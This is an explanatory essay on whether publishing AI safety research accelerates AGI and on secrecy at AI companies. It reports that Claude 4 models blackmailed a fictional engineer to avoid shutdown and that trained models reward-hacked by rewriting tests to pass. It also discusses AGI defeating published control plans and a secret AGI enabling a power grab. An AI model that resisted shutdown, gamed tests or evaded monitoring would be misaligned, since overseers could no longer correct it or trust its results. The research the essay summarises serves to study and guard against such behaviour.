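Christiano still thinks the research was worth doing. He argues that RLHF mattered little to AI companies' income at the time, since training a model to imitate good answers works nearly as well. He also argues that somebody would have developed RLHF once it mattered commercially. He thinks holding back useful methods makes people underestimate AI for longer, so progress is more abrupt when it comes. His "wild guess" was that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had brought powerful AI closer by a few days.

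Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disagreed in the comments. He thought RLHF was the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had done as much for AI research as $10 billion of extra investment, partly by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft. Christiano gave more of the credit to the free chat interface and the better underlying model. He accepted the $10 billion figure once it was clear that Habryka was comparing it with total AI spending of $200 billion to $500 billion a year. Christiano estimated that releasing ChatGPT had brought AGI closer by one to four weeks, and Habryka estimated eight to sixteen.

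A few weeks later, Microsoft's new Bing chatbot provided a rough test. It insulted and threatened its users, and outsiders guessed that Microsoft had trained it by imitation, without RLHF. Habryka took its behavior as evidence that imitation was a poor substitute for RLHF. Another commenter replied that Microsoft had trained it badly, and cited as evidence that Bing repeated itself in ways that earlier models trained by imitation did not.

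Even sixteen weeks is a small share of the time most people then expected AGI to take. But Habryka also worried about the number of companies in the race, which an estimate in weeks leaves out. Bostrom had worried more about a closer race than about AGI arriving earlier.

On the benefits, Christiano also conceded that the more ambitious methods he had hoped to test on top of RLHF needed models about a hundred times larger than he had expected. Safety researchers could perhaps have worked on something else until companies developed RLHF for their own reasons.

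### Interpretability and the "Hungry Hungry Hippos"

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a neural network. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic published a study of "induction heads", small mechanisms in a language model that find an earlier appearance of the current word and copy the word that followed it. If a story has mentioned "Mrs Pettigrew" and the model reaches "Mrs" again, an induction head makes the model more likely to predict "Pettigrew" next.

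That December, *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, a paper by Daniel Fu, Tri Dao and colleagues, applied the idea to state-space models. These models process long texts with less computation than transformers, the usual design for language models, but were worse at language. On two small artificial tests, one of them based on induction heads, existing state-space models had trouble recalling earlier words and comparing words across a text. The team designed a new component to fix this, and a small model that combined it with two ordinary transformer layers predicted text slightly better than a transformer of the same size. Mamba, a well-known later design, built on this work.

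This is a clear case of spillover, since engineers used a study of how models work to find what a rival design was missing. It is weaker evidence that interpretability has brought AGI closer. The other test came from older research unrelated to safety, so the team might have found the fault without Anthropic's paper.

People who fear AGI have argued for years over whether to publish safety research. Some would keep nearly all new ideas about AI among trusted safety researchers. A common reply is that there are too few safety researchers to speed up AI much. Suppose there are ten capability researchers for every safety researcher, all equally able, and the capability researchers alone would take ten years to build AGI. Even if every published safety result helped them as much as a capability result, they would need 9.1 years. If secrecy halved the speed of safety research, ten years of secret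 work would achieve as much as five years of open work. Publishing would therefore bring AGI less than a year sooner and add about four years' worth of safety research.

This argument is weak because it relies on averages. A few results, such as RLHF, may matter far more than the rest, and the average is no guide for an author who has one of them. The calculation also leaves out how much safety research remains. If researchers need thirty years to make AGI safe, neither policy lets them finish in time, and a delay might be more useful for giving governments a chance to act. Some people therefore suggest working on problems that will appear only in more powerful systems, since the solutions have little commercial use today, but it is hard to study the faults of a system nobody has built.

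### Safety scores that measure capability

A company can also present ordinary progress in capability as progress in safety. *Safetywashing* (2024), by Richard Ren and colleagues, looked for this in benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models. For dozens of chat models, the team combined each model's results on common capability tests into a single score, using the weighted average that best captured the differences between models. It then calculated how strongly results on each safety benchmark correlated with that score.

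Scores on many of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability. One was TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions. More capable models tended to do well on it anyway. Resistance to jailbreaks, the tricks that get a chatbot to break its rules, was much less correlated with capability.

An author could use a check like this when deciding what to publish. If a method improves a safety score only by making the model more capable, spreading it widely helps builders and adds little protection. But a benchmark that correlates weakly with capabilities may still be a bad test of safety, as Ren and colleagues point out, and a correlation across many models cannot show what a particular method does.

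Researchers can test a method directly by measuring safety and capability before and after applying it. *Alignment Pretraining* tested adding stories and articles about well-behaved AI to the training data. Models trained this way chose harmful actions much less often, while their average score on seven capability tests fell by 2 to 4 percentage points. This is good evidence that some safety methods do not make AI more capable, although the models were small.

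### Conjecture's rules for secrets

Conjecture, a London start-up, expected its safety research to turn up ways of making AI more capable, and wrote rules for handling them. Its head, Connor Leahy, had decided as a student not to release his copy of GPT-2. Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) divides projects into three levels. Only named people may know about a secret project, while a private project may be shared with members of chosen groups, such as another safety organisation, and a public project with anyone.

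Limiting secrets to a few people reduces the chance of a leak. If each of 30 employees has a 95% chance of keeping every secret, the chance that all of them do is 0.95^30, or 21%. At 99% each it is 74%, and at 90% it is 4%.

Conjecture counted code, techniques and theories for training networks faster as hazards. It also counted the news that it was using, or even interested in, a speed-up others had already published. This is what Bostrom calls an attention hazard, because knowing which techniques a capable team had picked could help a rival choose among the hundreds published.

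Conjecture planned to keep any project secret from the start if it could "conceivably" lead to more capable AI. Publishing a private result required the agreement of every project member and a strong majority of trusted outsiders. Conjecture was considering Christiano and Yudkowsky as two of those outsiders. Using outside judges was an improvement on MIRI's policy, which left the decision to MIRI. But a single member could still block a harmless and useful result, which is the reverse of the unilateralist's curse. Conjecture accepted that risk because it thought a leak could be catastrophic. It also acknowledged that secrecy had a drawback, since most ideas are not solutions and are valuable only because they help other people think.

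### Did warnings create the AGI companies?

In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had probably done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else. He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was teasing a critic, but he knew first-hand why OpenAI was started.

Some of the links between the warnings and the companies are well documented.

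| Company | Documented link | Still conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, 2010 | Its founders met Peter Thiel, an early investor, through Yudkowsky and the Singularity Institute's conference | That they would not have found another investor |
| OpenAI, 2015 | Musk and Altman had both publicly recommended Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, and gave the danger of AGI as a reason for founding the company | That they would not have entered AI for other reasons |
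| Anthropic, 2021 | Its founders left OpenAI to concentrate on safety, and Jaan Tallinn, a long-standing MIRI donor, led its first large funding round | That they would have built less capable AI if they had stayed |

Warnings clearly influenced who founded these companies and what they said they were for. It is much harder to show that the warnings brought AGI closer. Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's founders, had already written a doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence, and Google had its own large AI group, which invented the transformer. But if OpenAI would not have existed without the warnings, they may have brought AGI closer by at least the six months or so that Cottier thought OpenAI's papers on GPT-3 had saved other developers.

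Safety organisations also sent people to the companies. One critic complained that 80,000 Hours, a career advice charity, was listing engineering and product jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic among its hand-picked ways to do good. The charity removed one listing and kept most of the others. Defenders replied that worried employees can influence their colleagues and report recklessness, which outsiders cannot do.

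### Should people stop talking about control?

An AGI may also read safety publications. Stenseke (2025), in *Counter-productivity and suspicion*, defends two arguments against discussing how to control AGI. The first is that an AGI with harmful aims could use published control plans to work out how to defeat them. The second is that open discussion of control may lead an AGI to see people as a threat and treat them accordingly. He thinks both arguments probably extend to research on giving AI the right aims, though less directly.

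The first argument applies best to systems that are not yet much more intelligent than people, because a far more intelligent one could probably work out the likely controls for itself. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* argues that an AI that does not know the safeguards is more likely to make a mistake that gives it away.

Cryptographers have long assumed that the attacker knows how a cipher works and kept only the key secret. Safety researchers could likewise publish the general design of a monitoring system and withhold the particular test questions and traps. This would preserve most of the benefit of outside criticism. It would not help with a method that fails once the AI knows the method exists.

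The second argument seems weaker, because an AGI that people monitor, test and can switch off will have plenty of evidence that they do not fully trust it, whatever philosophers have published.

Stenseke rejects the objections he considers to the two arguments. But he also considers objections to silence as a policy, and reaches no firm conclusion about whether people should adopt it.

### What AI learns from stories about AI

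A language model trained on many accounts of AI turning on its makers might behave like the AI in those accounts. Several groups have tested this idea, usually called *self-fulfilling misalignment*.

In January 2025, Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic published *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, a study of a form of cheating in which a model gets a high score without doing what its user wanted. They trained models on invented documents that described Anthropic's model Claude as a habitual cheat but didn't show it cheating. In their largest model, this raised cheating from 4.7% to 9.1% of responses, while documents describing an honest Claude reduced it to 3.5%. The kind of further training companies normally use removed the most serious effects, such as rewriting a program's tests so that it always passed, but some milder ones remained.

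*Alignment Pretraining* trained models from scratch on different collections of text, then asked them to choose between a good and a harmful action in thousands of imagined situations. The researchers wrote extra documents about only some of the situations to see whether the documents' effect would spread to the rest.

| Text about AI in the training data | Harmful choices, situations in the extra documents | Harmful choices, other situations |
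|---|---|---|
| Ordinary internet text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about harmful AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The bad examples did only a little damage, and none in the other situations. After the usual later training, the model trained on them made fewer harmful choices than the one trained on ordinary text. The good examples had a much larger and more lasting effect.

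In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* used the same documents on a larger model that was also trained to reason through problems. The effects mostly disappeared on tests that did not resemble the documents. Models trained on good examples, bad examples or neither performed about the same on average in realistic tasks where they acted on their own. In conversation, models trained on either kind of example did as well as or better than a model trained on neither. OpenAI suggests that thinking about AI misbehaviour at all may make good behaviour easier to learn later, in which case safety writing could help.

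Anthropic found a stronger and more lasting effect. In tests, its Claude 4 models had sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being switched off. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded that the models' safety training had not covered situations where they acted on their own, so they fell back on what they had learned from internet text, including science fiction. Claude behaved worse, for example, when the AI in the test had another name. Training on documents about Claude's principles and stories about admirable AI reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, and in other experiments such improvements survived later training. In *Anthropic Says Claude Turned Evil for a Bizarre Reason*, Vermes (2026) objected that the company was blaming the rest of humanity for a fault in its own product. Anthropic itself reported a gap in its training, so it could have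 prevented the behaviour whatever people had written.

Models that learn to cheat in training sometimes become harmful in other ways, and researchers also disagree about whether documents describing cheating as separate from bad character can prevent this. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that such documents did prevent it, but *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found that they gave no protection.

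These experiments show that text about AI can change how a model behaves, but not that safety researchers' own papers and essays have made a commercial model more dangerous. The first experiment used about 150 million tokens (words or parts of words) of documents on a single theme, and the filter in *Alignment Pretraining* removed fiction and news along with safety writing.

### The cost of silence

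The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had its own reason to answer the charge, because *Alignment Pretraining* drew test questions from the group's *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI escapes human control. In *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, the group argues that later training shapes a model's values much more than the internet text it is trained on first, and that one more story is "a drop in the ocean". It adds that if the problem turns out to be serious, companies can leave such text out of the training data or add a million stories about good AI. The blackmail tests suggest that the group is too confident about later training, which works only on the situations it prepares a model for. But its point about filtering is strong. If a company removes an essay from its training data, people can still read it online, which they couldn't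 do if the researcher had never published it.

The people most worried about AGI are also the most likely to heed a call for silence. If they stayed silent, novelists and film-makers would still describe murderous machines, and companies would still promote their systems and the benefits of AGI, but voters and officials would hear little about the dangers from people who had studied them. Other developers would also miss findings about their own models. Anthropic's published blackmail tests, for example, covered models from across the industry, so its competitors learned of a fault in their own products.

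Physicists' warnings about fission in 1939 helped start the race for the bomb, and fear of AGI seems to have had a similar effect on some founders of AI companies. This is a good argument against having publicised AGI in 2010, when few investors took it seriously. The argument is much weaker now that the largest technology companies are already trying to build AGI and most governments have yet to decide what to do about these companies.

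Authors can reduce the remaining risk and still publish. Some already put a marker in files of test questions so that developers can find and exclude them from training, and they could add one to detailed accounts of how to escape monitoring. The marker works only if developers respect it, and it does not stop a trained model from finding the page in a web search.

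## Secrecy at the leading AI companies, 2023 to 2026

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI said it expected to publish less as concerns about safety and security grew. In March 2023 it released GPT-4, a more capable successor to the model behind ChatGPT, and kept secret almost everything about how it was built. The other leading companies soon routinely withheld such details too.

### Two reasons for one omission

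In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI disclosed that GPT-4 was a transformer trained to predict text, using public and licensed data, and then fine-tuned with RLHF. It withheld the model's size, the hardware, the computing power, the make-up of the data and the training method, most of which it had disclosed for GPT-3. OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models" as its reasons.

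OpenAI was much more open about how GPT-4 behaved, in what looks a lot like selective publicity. It published exam results, described the model's tendency to invent facts, and released a long document on dangerous requests and how it had tried to make the model refuse them. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) credits this mix of disclosures with influencing how the rest of the industry reports on its models.

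Leaving out the training method serves competitive and safety purposes equally well, but Ilya Sutskever, by then OpenAI's chief scientist, told *The Verge* that competition was the more important reason for the time being and that safety would matter more later. He also said OpenAI had been wrong to share its research so openly in its early years. OpenAI promised to show further details to outsiders who could advise it on weighing competition and safety against the scientific value of openness. Such advice would help the public judge the company's motives only if the advisers were free to publish it.

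### Anthropic, DeepMind and the start-ups

Anthropic explained its policy the same month in *Core Views on AI Safety*. The company publishes much of its work on understanding and controlling models, but generally does not publish research aimed at making them more capable, because it does not want to speed up the field.

Anthropic also held back a working chatbot. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research. Rivals had learned a great deal from seeing what GPT-3 could do, so keeping Claude private may have delayed them more than withholding a paper would have. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and in March 2023 Anthropic began offering Claude to customers, explaining that it was no longer so far ahead of what the public could already use. Anthropic has sold some of the most capable models in the world ever since, so rivals can see that its methods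 work even though it still withholds them.

At DeepMind the reasons were more openly commercial. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported, citing current and former researchers, that the laboratory was holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months and making authors persuade several colleagues before they could publish. One researcher could not imagine the company publishing the transformer paper today, as Google did in 2017. The sources also said that DeepMind had blocked a paper on weaknesses in ChatGPT because it might look like retaliation against a competitor. If so, a process for protecting trade secrets also kept a safety finding from being published. DeepMind said that it does publish work on security flaws, after giving the affected company time to fix them.

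John Ioannidis, who studies scientific practice at Stanford, searched for papers by all 317 AI start-ups that had ever been valued at more than $1 billion while still private (许, 2026, *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文*). He counted a paper only if someone from the company was its first or corresponding author. More than half of the companies had none. The 317 companies together produced about one in a thousand of the AI papers published in 2025. OpenAI alone received nearly 40% of the companies' citations, yet only eight of its roughly 4,500 employees had written five or more of the papers.

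These figures overstate the secrecy. Ioannidis did not count blog posts, technical reports or code releases, which is how most AI companies now announce their research. Many of the start-ups probably sell products built on other people's models and have no methods worth hiding. The count also leaves out Google and Meta, and it cannot show whether start-ups used to publish more. Still, the figures fit AI companies' incentives. Nur Ahmed, an AI researcher at the University of Arkansas, pointed out that a drug company can publish a discovery and still protect it with a patent, while an AI company gains little by explaining a technical advance.

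### How long o1's method stayed secret

In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI disclosed that it had trained the model by reinforcement learning and that results improved with more training and more time spent reasoning, but it did not disclose the details of the method. It also hid the raw reasoning from users, partly to keep its competitive advantage, since rivals could have trained their own models on the text.

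Ten weeks after the o1 preview, the Chinese company DeepSeek previewed a similar model. It released R1 on 20 January 2025, a little over four months after o1's preview, with weights anyone could download and a paper explaining how to make it.

The main idea was surprisingly simple. DeepSeek took an ordinary language model and had it write a group of answers to each of many problems in subjects such as mathematics and programming. A program checked the answers, giving 1 for a correct result and 0 for a wrong one, with a further reward for following the required format. The training algorithm then compared each answer with the others in its group:

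advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

If one answer in four is correct and the format rewards are equal, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The correct answer then gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training makes the text of the correct answer more likely and that of the wrong ones less likely. The model needed no examples of how to reason. On a difficult American mathematics competition, the share of problems it solved at the first attempt rose from 15.6% to 71%. R1 itself, which also learned from some written examples of reasoning, reached 79.8%, compared with 79.2% for the current version of o1 at the time.

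OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the output of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek later denied doing so deliberately, though the web pages it collected may have included some of that output. But DeepSeek could not have learned the training method by copying OpenAI's models, because their output did not show it. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, acknowledged that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. Another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, described a similar approach the same day DeepSeek released R1.

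OpenAI's lead was longer than four months, because the work had begun well before the launch. In November 2023, Reuters reported on an OpenAI project, then called Q*, that could solve some school mathematics problems. Counting from that report, the secret lasted about fourteen months. Rivals matched OpenAI's work in the last four of those months, after they could see that the approach worked. They may have started earlier, so the timing doesn't prove that this knowledge was what let them catch up, but the best-equipped companies had matched GPT-3 in much the same way.

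DeepSeek's paper then gave the method to the many groups that could not have found it themselves. It also listed approaches that had failed, which saved readers from trying them. The paper made OpenAI's secrecy much less effective, though OpenAI had no part in the decision to publish. As in the unilateralist's curse, one company that preferred to publish was enough to spread the method.

### What a better method is worth

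Some later figures show that the method was worth protecting. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning, so lower is better. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives this loss for several OpenAI models and their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
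|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3, the successor to o1 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 were equally good at predicting text, but o1 scored 15.5 points higher. GPT-4.5 predicted text considerably better than either but still scored below o1. Some of o1's advantage came from the computing power used for reinforcement learning and long reasoning, not only from a clever method. But Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best scores began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when companies turned to reasoning models. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, which the group again attributed to reasoning models.

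The index comes from work by Ho and colleagues, who published *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* in December 2025. They gave each model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a steepness *a*, chosen so that the model's expected score on the benchmark is

1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Because all models and benchmarks share one scale, researchers can compare an old model with a new one even if they have no tests in common. Using this scale, Ho and colleagues estimated that the computing needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of about six each year.

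At that rate, a company with a year's lead in methods can spend $100 million to train a model that would cost its rival $600 million. DeepMind's six-month delay would give it a cost advantage of about 2.4 times (the square root of six) if the withheld papers contained all of the progress and nobody else made any. The four months between o1 and R1 would give an advantage of about 1.8 times. These are upper limits, because much of the progress is public or happens in several places at once.

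In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that better algorithms had contributed most of the recent growth in capability. Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that were the most capable of their time, and outsiders had usually overestimated the number. Kaplan still called computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since researchers need it to test which ideas work.

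Governments can limit the spread of nuclear weapons by guarding fissile material, because no one can build a bomb without it. Computing power, the nearest counterpart in AI, is a weaker barrier because developers need much less of it each year to build a model of a given ability. Algorithmic secrets therefore account for more of the leading companies' advantage than bomb designs did for the nuclear powers. They are also harder to guard, because engineers who change jobs can remember the methods they used.

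### The evidence METR could not publish

In autumn 2026, Anthropic's secrecy about its methods became an obstacle to judging the danger of AI models building their successors. Models now do much of this work, and if that makes progress faster and faster, safety researchers and governments may have very little time to respond. The public therefore has a strong interest in knowing how much AI is speeding up research inside the companies.

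Until then, the public mostly had to rely on the companies' own claims. In April, Redwood Research complained in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that Anthropic seemed to claim a fourfold productivity gain from its model Mythos. The company had published almost nothing about the survey behind the figure, and it was unclear what the figure meant.

From August to October, Anthropic let METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, investigate the question inside the company. METR, which took no payment, interviewed staff about fifteen times and studied internal records, including the scores of unreleased models. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October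 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or three times. They guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, and were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

Anthropic had the right to remove anything from the assessment that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. It told the evaluators the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the missing material included estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measurements, and details of forecasts and of the bottlenecks that might slow research.

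This information is useful both for safety and for building AI. An official deciding whether to slow AI development needs to know what could hold it back, and a rival could use the same list to decide where to put money and researchers. Anthropic therefore had a serious reason for the cuts, but it also had a commercial one. Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. McCandlish also acknowledged that the cuts made METR's work harder to check.

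The public evidence supports widely different estimates of how much AI progress has sped up. On Anthropic's capability index, the evaluators found growth at 1.9 times the earlier rate, but other reasonable calculations gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Across models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. A figure of 1.1 would mean progress has barely sped up, while 2.9 would mean a year now brings nearly three years of progress at the old rate. Most of the team concluded from the hidden evidence that the true figure was near two.

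METR wrote that much of the unpublished evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were also unsure, so publishing everything would not have settled the matter. But outside criticism is most useful when the evidence is ambiguous, and nobody outside the two organisations could offer any.

The arrangement still gave the public information that Anthropic had not published. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic had said that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, according to Brinsa, the company put its central estimate just below two and thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the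 "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of the time was low, and also found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its own early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

The physicists and virologists of earlier cases had rarely had such a go-between. METR could report its main conclusions, state that Anthropic had made cuts, and indicate which conclusions depended on the missing material. Readers therefore knew roughly what had been left out. But the arrangement works only to the extent that the evaluator is independent, and the evaluator depends on the company for access. Bot Mutiny notes METR's warning that it might lose access in future because of its willingness to criticise redactions. It also reports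 that Anthropic had offered a job to one team member, who declined, and that halfway through, the company dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between safety and capability.

The dropped check is awkward for Anthropic, because in September it had proposed publishing such figures. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* called for companies to measure how much of a company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates its computing. Anthropic published its first figures, but an outside check would have made the computing figure much easier to believe.

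More people could also see some of the evidence without it becoming public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts the redactions as necessary for getting the assessment at all, but wants Congress to subpoena the full version. A fixed publication date might also help. If methods improve sixfold a year, details that would help a rival in November 2026 may be nearly worthless two years later. The drawback is that the public needs the information now.

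### Who edits the evaluators?

METR's redactions came just after a dispute over how much control AI companies should have over what outside evaluators publish. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that companies should not edit outside evaluators' main findings before publication, and OpenAI soon made a similar promise. On 13 October Reuters, citing two people who knew about the talks, reported that both companies had wanted strict control over publication until at least 5 October (summarised in Stan 2026, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*). The companies feared that evaluators working in their offices would carry secrets to competitors.

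Anthropic and OpenAI both disputed parts of the story. Anthropic said evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish, but it reviewed and approved reports from new firms while those firms learned how its models worked. OpenAI said it did not want to approve whole reports. It said it usually removed secret details, and evaluators could say so if the cuts were large.

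The negotiators had also discussed banning evaluators from working at two companies at once. This would make leaks less likely, but few people are qualified to do such work, and an evaluator who has seen only one company cannot tell whether its precautions are unusually weak.

Two days after the Reuters report, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving METR access similar to an employee's. The company argued that it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people and some, such as details of computing and training, was commercially sensitive. Instead, evaluators would see the evidence on the public's behalf.

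Whether that is good enough depends on what the published report leaves out. In 2025 METR redacted some details from its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, including some of the longer extracts from the model's reasoning, but Sato, a METR staff member, said none of the cuts affected the evaluation's conclusions. For a September 2026 evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text (METR 2026). In November Anthropic left METR's conclusions unchanged but removed most of the support for them.

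### Kokotajlo's case against secret AGI

Companies can also keep the existence of a powerful system secret. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, argued that this would be a disaster if the system were AGI. He guessed that leading companies typically announce a new capability three to nine months after they first have it. He expected the leaders of an AGI project to hide the AGI for longer, for fear of competitors, a public outcry or a government shutdown, while using it to build even more powerful systems.

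A few dozen people would then have to judge whether the systems were safe. Kokotajlo thought they would probably get it wrong. Some faults in a very capable AI lead it to stop people from noticing or correcting them, and in hurried work one such fault may be enough to make the group fail. If the group succeeded, it would control systems that could help it take over the government and eventually the world. Kokotajlo expected the White House to be told, since a president who knew the secret would regard a whistleblower as a traitor. He compared this with the Manhattan Project, which hid the bomb from Congress but failed to hide it from the Soviet Union.

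Kokotajlo had once believed, like Bostrom, that openness would make the race closer and help whoever cut corners on safety. He gave three reasons for changing his mind. First, the race was happening anyway, and he now expected competitors to go about as fast as they could whatever the leader announced. Second, he had thought of openness as all or nothing, when a company could reveal what its systems can do without releasing their weights. Third, he had taken the concentration of power too lightly, because he had assumed it would be enough for good people to win the race.

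Kokotajlo therefore proposed that companies publish their internal models' best test scores and a written argument for why these models are safe. They would also let at least 10,000 outside researchers study the models through monitored online access, and let employees criticise the safety argument in public without asking permission. He estimated that 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower would then go into checking the systems. He was not very confident in any of this, and he admitted that it would help some dangerous people learn things sooner, but he thought foreign governments would learn most of these things by spying anyway.

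This is also selective publicity, but with a different boundary from OpenAI's or Anthropic's. Kokotajlo would reveal capabilities before a company sells them, so rivals would learn early that something is possible. The cases of GPT-3 and o1 suggest that knowing this can help rivals a good deal, and that Kokotajlo was too quick to assume they could not go any faster. Anthropic evidently thinks its rivals could still speed up, since it would otherwise have had less reason to redact METR's assessment. But that assessment also supports Kokotajlo, because the evaluators needed the scores of unreleased models to see that the faster progress would probably last. People who watch only public releases may see the acceleration too late.

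In the best reply to Kokotajlo's essay, a commenter argued that whoever chooses the goals of a superhuman AI holds the power, and that publicity does not change who that is. If the developers announce what they have, the government may take it from them, and if they try to let the public decide, nobody knows a reliable way to combine the wishes of all humanity into one set of instructions. This is a strong objection to the hope that openness will spread power. Kokotajlo's proposals do little to answer it, though they would give legislators and courts a chance to act before the goals were settled. The objection does not weaken the safety argument for openness, because thousands of researchers can look for faults in a system even if they have no say over its goals.

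### What California and New York require

Governments have begun to require some disclosure. Most of the duties in California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and of outside evaluators' role in them. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and they may not punish employees who report serious dangers to the authorities.

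The law does not require anyone to publish algorithms, training methods or weights. A company may redact documents it publishes to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must then describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing what the redaction protects, and keep the full version for five years. Investigators can later check whether the company's reasons for a redaction were honest, which nobody could do with the omissions from the GPT-4 report.

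The law's weak point is its trade-secret exemption. Most knowledge of how to build general AI is a trade secret, and so is much of the evidence about how fast AI is speeding up research. A company could probably cite the exemption to withhold what Anthropic withheld from METR's readers, without having to claim that publication was dangerous.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar. Large developers must publish safety frameworks, which they may redact, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The penalty for a first violation is up to $1 million, a small sum for a company that spends hundreds of millions training a model.

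Neither law would give the public what Kokotajlo asked for. California requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, but these summaries are confidential, and the public reports are due only when a model is released. Officials may therefore learn of a dangerous system months before the public does. That is better than nobody outside the company knowing, but Kokotajlo's fear was partly that a few officials would know while the public did not.

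Better algorithms may also narrow what the law covers. California defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and Kaplan has disclosed that most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than that. If his count covers every stage of training, Anthropic does not have to publish the report required for each new frontier model on those models, though it does so anyway. A less willing company that had once trained a model above the threshold would still need a framework, but it could use secret methods to build later models below the threshold and would not have to publish reports on them.

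## Proposals to ban the publication of AI algorithms

California and New York let AI companies keep their training methods secret, but neither state bans publishing them. Some people who fear AGI want governments to make publishing such methods a crime. They would usually forbid the research too, because a company that withholds a method can still use it.

### The case for a ban

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argued for a ban in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and on its website. They believe that a superintelligence, an AI much better than people at every mental task, will kill everyone if anyone builds it with methods like today's. They conclude that governments have to stop all attempts to build one, mainly by controlling the specialised chips that developers use for training.

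The website's page *Why a research ban?* explains why controlling chips would not be enough. The 2017 paper that introduced the transformer made it practical to train useful AI on commercial hardware. Nobody knows whether superintelligence is one such breakthrough away or five. If people could train powerful AI on ordinary computers, governments would have to control those too, and would probably fail sooner. A research ban is partly meant to avoid this far more intrusive control.

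Yudkowsky and Soares estimate that making it illegal to publish clever new algorithms would deter "perhaps 99.9 percent of people and nearly all corporations". Police and intelligence agencies would deal with the rest, who would have far less funding than academics have now. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that no law can stop scientists from thinking about algorithms in private, and that some might share results through an underground network. They still expect research to slow considerably, especially if governments pursued such networks as seriously as they would pursue someone enriching uranium in a garage.

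They give no evidence for the 99.9% figure, and its meaning depends on how many people it covers. MIRI's own researchers estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, that about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and that millions or tens of millions know the technical basics. One in a thousand would be 5 company researchers, 70 conference-goers, or 10,000 people out of ten million. As in the unilateralist's curse, any one of them could publish a dangerous method. But they would work without salaries, large computers or many colleagues, so they would probably make far fewer discoveries than the field does today.

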